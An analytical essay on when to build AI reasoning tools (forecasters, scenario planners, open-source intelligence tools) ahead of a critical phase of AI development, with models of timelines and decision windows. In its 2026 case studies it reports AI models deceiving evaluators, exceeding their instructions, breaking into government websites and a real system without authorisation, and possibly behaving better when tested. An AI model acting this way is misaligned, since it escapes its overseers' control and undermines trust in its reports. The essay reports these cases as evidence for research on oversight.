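# Timing arguments for having epistemic AI ready before the most dangerous phase of AI development

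## The argument and its terms

Epistemic AI means AI systems and tools that help people form accurate beliefs and reason well. Examples include forecasting systems, fact-checkers, and programs that let someone work through the consequences of a decision before making it. Early versions of all three exist. Proponents of the timing argument expect these tools to matter most during a fairly short period in which companies and governments make hard-to-reverse decisions about very powerful AI. They think the tools need to be mature, trusted and in use by the time that period arrives.

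Most of the argument comes from three texts with overlapping authors, so they are closer to one school of thought than to three independent findings. The earliest is Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argued that AI will eventually do most of society's forecasting, research and explaining, and that early choices could affect how well it does so. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made timing central in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They discussed three groups of applications that could lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster): epistemic tools, tools that help groups coordinate, and tools aimed at one specific danger, such as automated safety research. They recommended that perhaps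 around 30% of people in the existential-risk field focus on speeding up such applications, and thought the share could later exceed half. The 30% figure covers all three groups and is a judgement, with no calculation behind it. In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden asked in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* what changes once AI does much of the work of building the tools.

### Three examples

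Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools in enough detail to judge them. One is on-demand forecasting, or "ambient superforecasting", named after superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. A user types in a question such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question is too vague to score, so the system first turns it into several precise ones. For each, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for further evidence and produces a probability. It then uses the results to answer the original question, and warns the user where the precise questions fail to capture it. Developers can improve such a system steadily, because most questions eventually resolve and the predictions can then be scored. Forethought judged in February 2026 that existing systems were comparable to strong human forecasters. It also noted a weakness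 that bears directly on decisions about AI. Past frequencies help least when there are few precedents, as is the case for some of the most important questions.

Scenario planning explores what might happen and what would change it, whereas a forecast gives the odds of an outcome. Organisations do scenario planning today with workshops and a lot of expert time. In the automated version, the user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system identifies the main actors and plays their parts, while a "game master" program judges what each move leads to. After hundreds of runs, the system reports which outcomes were common and which early choices affected them most. Checking this system is hard, since nobody can tell before 2030 whether its scenarios for 2030 were informative, and a consistent bias in the game master would skew every run.

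The remaining example automates open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information that investigative journalists and intelligence agencies do. A reader clicks on a reported statement by a company or government and gets a page on the likely incentives behind it, what it implies about undisclosed facts, and the evidence for each interpretation. The page draws on financial filings, organisational structures and past behaviour. But people often want this analysis most when the relevant information is private, and it is much easier to generate plausible explanations than to know which one is right.

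These three come from Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which also includes programs that track how reliable a speaker has been on a topic, and automated briefings for people about to make a decision.

### Timelines, takeoff and crunch time

Timelines are estimates of when AI will have transformative effects. They are better expressed as probability distributions than as single dates, because the spread is often very wide. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one forecaster's distribution had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives one point on such a distribution, a probability of a bit under 30% that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. That is almost double the author's earlier figure.

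Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing, running and interpreting AI research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, as a skill separate from coding, so a company could automate all its coding and still depend on people for direction.

Once AI does AI research, its improvements can feed back into the next round. An intelligence explosion happens when this feedback loop makes capabilities rise much faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the loop doesn't guarantee an explosion, because AI that improves AI might only multiply the speed of progress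 by some factor, or the gains might diminish until they stop. A fast explosion generally requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before, even as good research ideas get harder to find.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The forecaster with the 2032 median gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow in less than three. Takeoff could be fast or slow whether automation arrives early or late, but beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed tend to move together. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in November 2026 that the recent evidence for shorter timelines is also evidence for an intelligence explosion.

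Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses "crunch time" for the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she treated twelve months as a plausible default length and said she would much rather it lasted ten years or more. She hopes people will use crunch time to direct AI labour to protective work, including tools for finding the truth and reaching compromises. That needs a window of at least six months or a year. She said the plan would fail if AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold.

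The decision window is the period when people make the crucial decisions about powerful AI and can still change outcomes. It overlaps with crunch time but may open earlier, because some ideas, such as a treaty between the United States and China, need years to become familiar. The readiness lag is the delay between the opening of that window and the time when decision-makers have and use adequate tools. If the window lasts twelve months and the lag is nine, decision-makers have good tools for the final three months. Cutting the lag by six months would give them nine months with the tools. If the window lasts only three months, the same cut would not help, because the window would close by the time the tools were in use.

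### The five premises

The timing argument then runs as follows.

1. A few decisions during the transition to powerful AI will matter far more than most.
2. Better reasoning would improve those decisions.
3. By default, adequate tools will not be in use in time.
4. Work done now can bring them into use sooner.
5. Waiting to do that work would forfeit the benefit.

Nobody can test in advance whether a few decisions will dominate the transition, so the evidence for premise 1 has to come from history and from analysis of which choices are hard to reverse. Cotra accepts the premise because, if automated research compresses ten or more years of AI progress into one or two, whoever decides how to use AI labour during that period will have far less time than usual to notice and correct a mistake.

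Premise 2 rests on the idea of unforced errors, outcomes that almost nobody with power wants and that happen because people misjudge the situation. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from such errors. He wrote that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he knew that people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. Experiments on whether people decide better with good forecasts or advice, and studies of past crises in which leaders had good information, would test the premise more directly than one person's estimate. A serious difficulty is that people can see a danger clearly and still have reasons to act in ways that increase it. Cotra thinks the most likely way for AI companies' safety plans to fail is that competitive pressure stops them from moving enough AI labour from capabilities to safety. Better beliefs at one company wouldn't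 remove that pressure, but shared beliefs across companies and governments might if they made an agreement possible.

On premise 3, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that they find it hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades, and that the available head start may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable ones. Tools that are harder to envision or have weaker commercial incentives might gain many months or even years. Cotra gives a reason to expect reasoning tools to lag behind other applications. AI improves fastest where developers have ground truth, meaning a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, which they can use to train or test a system. Developers can check code by running it, but moral philosophy and policy design have no equally clear test, and she warned that AI for such work "just may not be that good" by default. Comparisons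 of AI performance across kinds of task and records of how long earlier tools took to spread are both relevant to this premise.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that people could now collect specialised training data, design tests, win support for devoting computing power to these tools, and fix obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as poor interfaces. They also suggest building scaffolds, the software around a model (prompts, search, memory, checking steps) that makes it perform a task better without retraining. Some of the work proceeds at human speed however good the AI gets. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden give the example of recording researchers' internal discussions so that future systems can learn from them, since more computing power cannot recover discussions that nobody recorded. The best evidence for premise 4 would be whether earlier head starts lasted, in particular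 whether specialised datasets and scaffolds kept their value when the next general model came out.

Premises 3 and 4 together limit the argument to tools that are feasible but that nobody yet has enough reason to build or adopt. They exclude tools that companies will build promptly without help, and tools that can't gain much from help because current models are far too weak.

Even if early work helps, waiting could be better if the same work takes far fewer resources later. Premise 5 therefore requires a comparison of both resources and timing. Proponents stress the order in which capabilities arrive because, when progress is fast, a delay of a few months may mean that a dangerous ability comes before the tool that would have helped people handle it. Finnveden adds the political point that people may support a powerful new method of inquiry while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs,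 and oppose it once they learn that it won't.

### The case for waiting

Someone can agree that epistemic AI matters a great deal and still think that early work on it is mostly wasted, because better general models will bring good reasoning tools anyway. Finnveden takes this worry seriously and gives two reasons for it. The first is the "bitter lesson", the pattern in which methods that exploit more computation overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. A forecasting scaffold with carefully designed steps may improve accuracy this year, but next year's model may do better without it. The second is competition from richer organisations, which already have huge incentives to train models on synthetic data and to build agents that can handle long tasks. He expected a lot of work on short-run improvements to stop mattering after a couple of years. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*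 (Qureshi, 2025) encourages some people to enter the field but calls it immature. Zershaaneh Qureshi's post introducing the article lists among the pitfalls the chance that others would have built the same tools by default.

Automated research strengthens the case for waiting. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden themselves expect that anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Cotra points out that AI at crunch time will by definition be good at AI research, so people could direct it at whatever skills it still lacks. She has considered whether a large foundation should hold billions of dollars ready to buy AI labour then. On this view, AI could do very cheaply in a few years what would take people a year today. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that when people can realistically wait and have a job done cheaply later, they can work on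 something else in the meantime.

They reply that a temporary advantage is worth working for if it falls in a critical period. Cotra also rejects doing nothing until crunch time. She would specialise now in the work that will be hardest for AI to do then, especially work with long lead times.

### Capability, product and institution

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "ready", which can describe a capability, a product or an institution. The capability is ready when a model can reason well enough, for example to give trustworthy probabilities about how a rival government will respond to an export ban. The product is ready when a busy official can use that capability through a tool that makes vague questions precise, keeps confidential material safe and explains its answers. The institution is ready when people with authority have access to the product, know where it is reliable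 and consult it before they decide.

Years can pass between a method working and people widely adopting it. Human forecasting methods work, for example, but Finnveden observes that they have not "taken off". He guesses that they never helped enough for skilled forecasters to beat experienced professionals in the professionals' own fields, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since people already measure AI performance with numbers and its growing advantages will give organisations a strong incentive to switch. But Forethought cautions that a tool can benefit an organisation as a whole and still go unused unless a particular person or group inside it will stake their reputation on it.

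In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote that model quality had been the central constraint on epistemic AI two years earlier, but that the lack of serious development effort had since become a bigger one. They expect computing power, ground truth, and adoption and trust to matter more as AI takes over the development work.

General AI progress supplies much of the capability that epistemic AI needs, and it makes products cheaper to build now that AI can write much of the software. It does less to speed up adoption by institutions, where completing security reviews, following purchasing rules and building track records all take time. In its written summary of the Cotra interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (2026), 80,000 Hours reports her concern that slow government adoption could leave regulators with "horses and buggies" while the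 companies they regulate have "fast cars".

Early work could also do lasting damage in institutions through trust lock-in, where widely trusted tools keep their position without deserving the trust. A mediocre tool could become locked in simply by arriving before better ones. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden doubt that early effort makes this more likely, because some tool will come first in any case, and they want outsiders to be able to audit the competing tools. Their answer depends on early developers building something that deserves trust. A forecasting tool's record can demonstrate this, but there will be much less evidence for a tool that settles political or philosophical disputes.

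## The decisions that reasoning tools would need to inform

If a few decisions will matter far more than the rest, it should be possible to list the likely ones and ask what information each would require. One company's managers can make some of these decisions in days, but others involve legislatures or rival governments and could take years.

### What people will have to decide

A developer usually automates its research gradually. Staff let AI write code, then run experiments, then choose which experiments to run, and each step looks like a small extension of the last. Managers deciding when to stop would need to know how much AI was already speeding up the work, which is hard to establish even from inside the company. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence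 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to read it.

Releases get most of the public attention, but a developer's staff usually use a model first, sometimes giving it access to the company's code and computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. So the decision to start using a model internally deserves as much scrutiny as the decision to release it.

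Both decisions require someone to accept or reject a claim that the model is safe enough. The tests used to support that claim may be too easy. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which Anthropic lists as a possible limitation of its own assessment.

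Handing work to AI is different from handing it authority. If a model writes and runs an experiment, a researcher can check the result. If it decides which experiments get computing power, or approves another model's work, the company loses some of its ability to notice mistakes. Before giving a model that authority, managers would want to know the kind of thing METR found in the June evaluation. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, and METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

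A government can require tests, block a release, take over a project or leave the decision to the company. Its routine procedures may determine how fast it acts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. A key US meeting on whether to authorise it took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

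The table also covers decisions to slow down, agreements between rivals, and the treatment of AI systems that might have moral status, meaning their interests would matter for their own sake. The times are rough judgements that draw on practice in 2026 and on Cotra's guess that crunch time might last about a year.

| Decision | Who decides | Time likely to be available | Hardest question of fact | What a tool could contribute |
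|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automating research | Company leaders and research managers | Months, in many small steps | How much is AI speeding up research, and is the effect growing? | Forecasts of the next models' abilities, with warning signs that managers agree on beforehand |
| Use a model internally | Company leaders and safety staff | Days to weeks | What does the model do when it thinks nobody is checking? | Searches of very large numbers of activity logs |
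| Release a model | Company leaders, sometimes with outside evaluators | Weeks | Will the safeguards hold against determined misuse? | Estimates of likely misuse, and comparisons with earlier releases |
| Accept a safety claim | Boards, evaluators, regulators | Weeks to a few months | Would the tests have exposed a dangerous model? | A check of each step in the argument and the evidence for it |
| Slow down | Company leaders or governments | Weeks to months | What would the extra time achieve, and what would rivals do with it? | Forecasts for each option, and scenarios of rivals' responses |
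| Hand over authority | Companies, agencies, armed forces | Months, often without a formal decision | Is the AI's judgement good where people cannot check it? | Records of past advice, and trials against human decision-makers |
| Intervene as a government | Heads of government, legislatures, regulators | Days in an emergency, years for a law | How serious and how near is the danger? | Quick briefings that separate established facts from companies' claims |
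| Make and trust an agreement | Rival companies or governments | Years to prepare, perhaps weeks to conclude | Is the other side complying? | Analysis of public evidence by methods both sides accept |
| Treat AI systems as having moral status | Developers, legislatures, courts | Years for a full answer, but developers already act on some assumption | Do these systems have experiences that matter? | A map of the theories and of what evidence would count for each |

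An outside evaluator may get very little of this time. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave METR (2026) 10 business days of access to the model. METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

### Which decisions can wait

People could in principle put off a hard question until they have better tools for answering it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme version of this plan, in which humanity focuses on aligning AI (making it do what its developers intend) and then asks the resulting superintelligence to solve everything else. They think this would work for some problems but not others.

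Leaving decisions to a future AI adviser fails most obviously when a decision has to be made before the adviser exists. A company has to decide whether to use its latest model internally long before it has a trustworthy superintelligence to consult. Deferring safety claims to an AI is also circular, because nobody can safely rely on an AI to judge whether it is itself trustworthy.

An opportunity can also close early. The first government to respond to a dangerous model will set a precedent, and some institutions change so slowly that work has to start well before anyone needs the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a "veil of ignorance" argument, which applies best to agreements between rivals. Two countries that don't know which will lead in AI both have a reason to promise to share power. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to do so. A superintelligent mediator could draft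 a better treaty, but by the time one exists, the leading country might no longer want a treaty.

Other decisions affect when people will get help from reasoning tools, how good that help will be and who can use it. If a company gives capable AI advisers to its own executives but withholds them from regulators, the regulators will have to decide how to respond without them.

Decisions about how to treat AI systems are easier to defer, at least in part. Nobody needs a complete theory of consciousness this decade, but developers already copy, retrain and retire models, so they need an interim policy, ideally one they can revise. Storing retired models, for example, would let later decision-makers reverse a mistake that deletion would make permanent. The details of who should own what in space can also wait, provided that nobody claims most of it first, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want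 work on the legal framework to begin early.

So for most rows of the table, the only decision people cannot defer is a provisional one. A tool that showed them which options a choice would close off could be useful even if it could not identify the best one.

### Why irreversibility matters

The harder a decision is to undo, the more people need to learn before making it, because they are less able to learn by trying it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference reversibility makes.

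Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the developer can withdraw it quickly if it is. Deploying it produces a benefit of \$1 billion if it is safe and harm of \$2 billion if it is dangerous, so deployment is worth \$0.85 billion on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2). A perfect safety test would raise this to \$0.95 billion by preventing the deployment of a dangerous model, so the test is worth only \$0.1 billion.

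Now suppose nobody can withdraw the model once it is released, and the harm would be \$100 billion. The expected value of deployment falls to minus \$4.05 billion, so a developer with accurate beliefs doesn't deploy and gets nothing. The perfect test is now worth \$0.95 billion, over nine times as much as before, because it lets the developer deploy in the 95% of cases where the model is safe.

The largest gain comes from correcting a developer who underestimates the risk. If its managers put the risk at 0.5%, they expect to gain about \$0.5 billion and deploy. Persuading them that the true figure is 5% saves \$4.05 billion on average, even though nobody has learned whether this model is dangerous.

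Waiting can be irreversible too. A government that spends a year studying an agreement may find that the other side no longer wants one. Caution is therefore not always the better choice, and decision-makers benefit from having the analysis ready when a choice comes up, particularly if it comes up suddenly.

Speed makes these decisions harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's history running ten times faster while people think at their normal pace. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier course. This is a guess about an alternative history, but it fits the general point that people with less time have fewer chances to discard a bad first idea, even without the effects of stress on judgement.

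### Three cases from 2026

Decisions of this kind are already being made, and three from 2026 show how differently information can enter into them.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, published hours earlier, that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

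OpenAI had earlier warnings about its models in general. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in the week before the announcement, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation.

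A better forecast would probably have done little to improve the September decision. The company's own tests had found the problem, and its managers acted before the release date at some commercial cost. It is hard to say how much the test results mattered compared with outside pressure, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

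People outside OpenAI heard about the decision from a newspaper and had to rely on the company's description of the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. If a government made such decisions instead, it would need its own access to the evidence and a way to interpret it quickly.

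In mid-August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models as of July. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic's case on misalignment rests on a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds it knows about.

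About ten weeks later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment of that chain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, that reassurance won't last as the models improve.

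A second verdict, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then the models were almost four months old and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

In this case people had a lot of information but disagreed about what conclusions it supported. Faster analysis would help, and AI could plausibly check a long safety argument step by step in much less than ten weeks. Anthropic already does something like this. Its report includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by its own model, Claude. But outsiders have reason to discount that review, because the model comes from the company under assessment and may resemble the models in question.

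Reviewers also had limited access to evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. METR had far more access for the November assessment of research acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public and legislatures can't use reasoning tools to analyse evidence they don't have.

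In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company did not find out until August. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, but it had missed a set of transcripts that staff later came across while gathering material to share with METR.

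Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

In this case, the developer did not know for about seven months what its own model had done, so it could not take that into account when deciding how to test and use later models. No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts in a reasonable time, which makes this one of the clearest cases for AI tools that establish facts. It also shows the value of outside scrutiny, since preparing to share evidence with METR exposed the gap.

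Even then, the facts did not settle what the incidents meant. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that hacking incidents were due to misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

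### Ignorance or incentives

The Anthropic incident supports the premise that better information would improve decisions, while the Astra case suggests that decision-makers sometimes know enough already. Finnveden's claim that most takeover risk comes from unforced errors is about which situation will be more common. In his essay for Forethought, he extends the claim to human extinction. Almost nobody wants extinction, and he strongly suspects that the majority could stop the few who do from causing it.

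His estimate that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of takeover compares his current estimate of the risk with the risk in a world where people see it accurately. A tool would only make that world somewhat more likely, so it would reduce the risk by less. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20% overall and 8% if decision-makers are well calibrated, and that they have a 25% chance of becoming so. The risk if they are poorly calibrated must then be 24%. If good tools raised the chance of calibration from 25% to 35%, the overall risk would fall from 20% to 18.4%. That is far less than a halving, but it would still be a very large benefit for a set of software tools.

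Another reason to expect less from a forecasting tool is that a world in which leaders judge AI risk well probably also has more honest companies and more competent governments. Some of the lower risk in that world would come from those qualities, which the tool would not supply.

The incentives objection is that a company may understand the danger and still go ahead for fear of losing ground to a rival. Amodei's defence of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, shows how this reasoning can sway someone who takes the risks seriously. Amodei argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier. Calvin criticises Anthropic for, among other things, revising its safety policy to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He also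 lists costly choices the company made for safety, including delaying one of its models, so competition has not determined everything Anthropic does.

A small example from game theory shows when beliefs would matter. Two companies each choose whether to pause. Leaving catastrophe aside, each gets 3 if both pause and 4 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. In a catastrophe, each company loses 100. On a low estimate, the probability of catastrophe is 2% if both continue and 1% if only one does. On a high estimate, the figures are 15% and 12%. Each company's payoff is what it gets from the choices minus its expected loss from catastrophe.

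| Estimate of the danger | Both pause | Both continue | It continues alone | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| High | 3 | −11 | −2 | −12 |

On the low estimate, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to both continuing. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the incentives objection. On the high estimate, a company does better by pausing if its rival pauses (3 against −2), but by continuing if its rival continues (−11 against −12). A joint pause can then hold without punishment for breaking it, as long as each company expects the other to pause.

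Shared forecasts could change what rival companies are willing to do. If only one of two companies believes a high estimate of the risk, it will expect the other to continue development and will continue too. Each has to believe the estimate and know that the other believes it. A private forecasting tool inside one company therefore helps much less than a forecast that both trust.

Better beliefs do not always have this effect. If the companies' leaders care about only a fifth of the harm, because most of it falls on other people, even on the high estimate each company does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. Accurate forecasts might then be more useful to voters and governments, who bear the rest of the harm and can change the companies' incentives by law.

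Some events of 2026 fit the second row of the table better than the first. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter about pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for such pacing. People who thought the risk negligible would have little reason to sign, and people who thought their own company should stop regardless of its rivals would probably have asked for something else. But no chief executive had signed when the post appeared, and a company gives up much less by asking for a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone.

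A forecast can work this way only if rivals trust whoever produces or checks it. Finnveden suggests that organisations with different political affiliations could all verify the same AI system, or could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. Present arrangements are far from this. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, which he compares to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Those complaints concern the relationship between the two organisations, so they would apply just as much if METR had excellent AI tools.

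Incentives can also cause ignorance, so the two are harder to separate than the objection implies. Finnveden himself thinks that political and self-serving pressures distort people's beliefs today and will not disappear on their own. An executive whose company would profit from a low estimate of the risk may come to sincerely believe that estimate and prefer the forecasting tool that provides it.

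## How timelines and takeoff speed change the value of early work

The decisions described above could come next year or after 2040. A team choosing what to build now has to compare projects that would become useful in different years, without knowing when those decisions will come. People who study existential risk wrote about this problem a decade ago, and two of their arguments lead to opposite conclusions.

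### What to do early and what to leave for later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that the further away a danger is, the less people know about its form and what would help. Someone who starts very early may work on the wrong danger, the wrong part of the right one, or a problem that others would have solved anyway. For these reasons, Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

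Developers of epistemic tools could make any of these mistakes. A team could spend two years on a system for forecasting treaty compliance, then find that the crucial decision was whether a company should let one model approve another's work. Or it could build a tool for the right decision, then find that a general-purpose chatbot does the job better by the time anyone needs the tool.

Ord gave four reasons to start some kinds of work early anyway. One is course setting, which means noticing that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. Interviews with officials about the AI decisions they expect to face could stop several teams from building tools that nobody needs, and earlier interviews would save more effort. Another is self-improvement, which means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. An agency that teaches its staff in 2027 to turn vague worries into precise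 questions will still have that skill in 2030, whatever model it uses by then.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some work also has serial depth: each stage has to finish before the next can start, so extra people don't speed it up much. For example, a forecasting tool has to make predictions and wait for the outcomes before it has a track record to show a cautious buyer. Ord was least certain about serial depth, and noted that examples from business seem to span a couple of years at most.

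In 2014, Ord advised putting early effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. At the time, the median date that experts in one survey gave for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If the important decisions are now two to five years away, people can foresee them much better than Ord's readers could, and growth has less time to compound. His reasoning therefore supports more direct work on tools today than it did then.

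Ord also accepted early direct work when it helps people learn or attracts them to a field. One reply to his post argued more strongly that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. An agency that uses a working forecasting tool can learn what to ask for next time, even if the tool is obsolete within a year.

### The case for planning around early arrival

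*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to weight early scenarios more heavily than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives early, only people already working on its dangers will have had the chance to do so, whereas a late arrival would give many others time to contribute. Extra work usually achieves more when less has been done in total, so today's work matters more if AI arrives early.

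He put this into a model. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, he assumed, their chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the work they put in. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will get before people need the answer. The value of work aimed at early AI, relative to work aimed at late AI, is the product of three ratios:

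- the probability that AI arrives early, divided by the probability that it arrives late
- how relevant today's work would be to early AI, divided by how relevant it would be to late AI
- the total work people will do if AI arrives late, divided by the total if it arrives early

"Early" meant within 20 years, and "late" meant 20 to 70 years away. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives work aimed at early AI 3.3 times the value of work aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

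Cotton-Barratt then built a model that errs in the other direction by counting only growth. It assumes that raising the total work on a problem by 1% today keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The median guess was that late AI had so far received three times as much relevant work as early AI. An extra unit of work therefore raised the total for early AI by a larger percentage, but not by enough to offset early AI's lower probability. Work aimed at late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI (1 ÷ (0.22 × 3)).

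Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. Guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other two ratios at their medians, the direct-value result therefore ranges from about 0.5 to about 10. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as he acknowledged. If an extra unit of work is worth 1/√x instead of 1/x, a tenfold difference in total work changes the value of that unit by a factor of only about 3.2, and the advantage of early scenarios almost vanishes (0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1).

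Longer timelines could greatly increase the total work done on epistemic AI. If the main decisions come in 2028, people will make them with whatever a few companies and non-profits have built by then. If they come in 2040, software firms and governments will have had more than a decade to develop such tools for ordinary reasons. But returns may not diminish smoothly for a tool that needs official approval. A department can't use a forecasting system until it is approved, so work that stops just short of approval may achieve nothing.

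### How many decisions the tools would reach

Cotton-Barratt's argument is about when AI arrives. How long the decision window then stays open matters just as much, and a very simple model shows why. Suppose the window lasts W months, decisions fall evenly across it, and tools become usable L months after it opens. The share of decisions that people make with the tools is then

max(0, 1 − L/W).

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They show what happens when early work cuts the readiness lag from twelve months to six.

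| Length of window | Decisions covered, 12-month lag | Decisions covered, 6-month lag | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 9 months | 0% | 33% | 33 |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 24 months | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 60 months | 80% | 90% | 10 |

A modest speed-up is worth most at intermediate takeoff speeds, and the gain is largest when the window is exactly as long as the original lag. In a much longer window, people would have had the tools for most decisions anyway. In a three-month window, new tools arrive too late even with the speed-up, and only tools already in use when the window opens can help.

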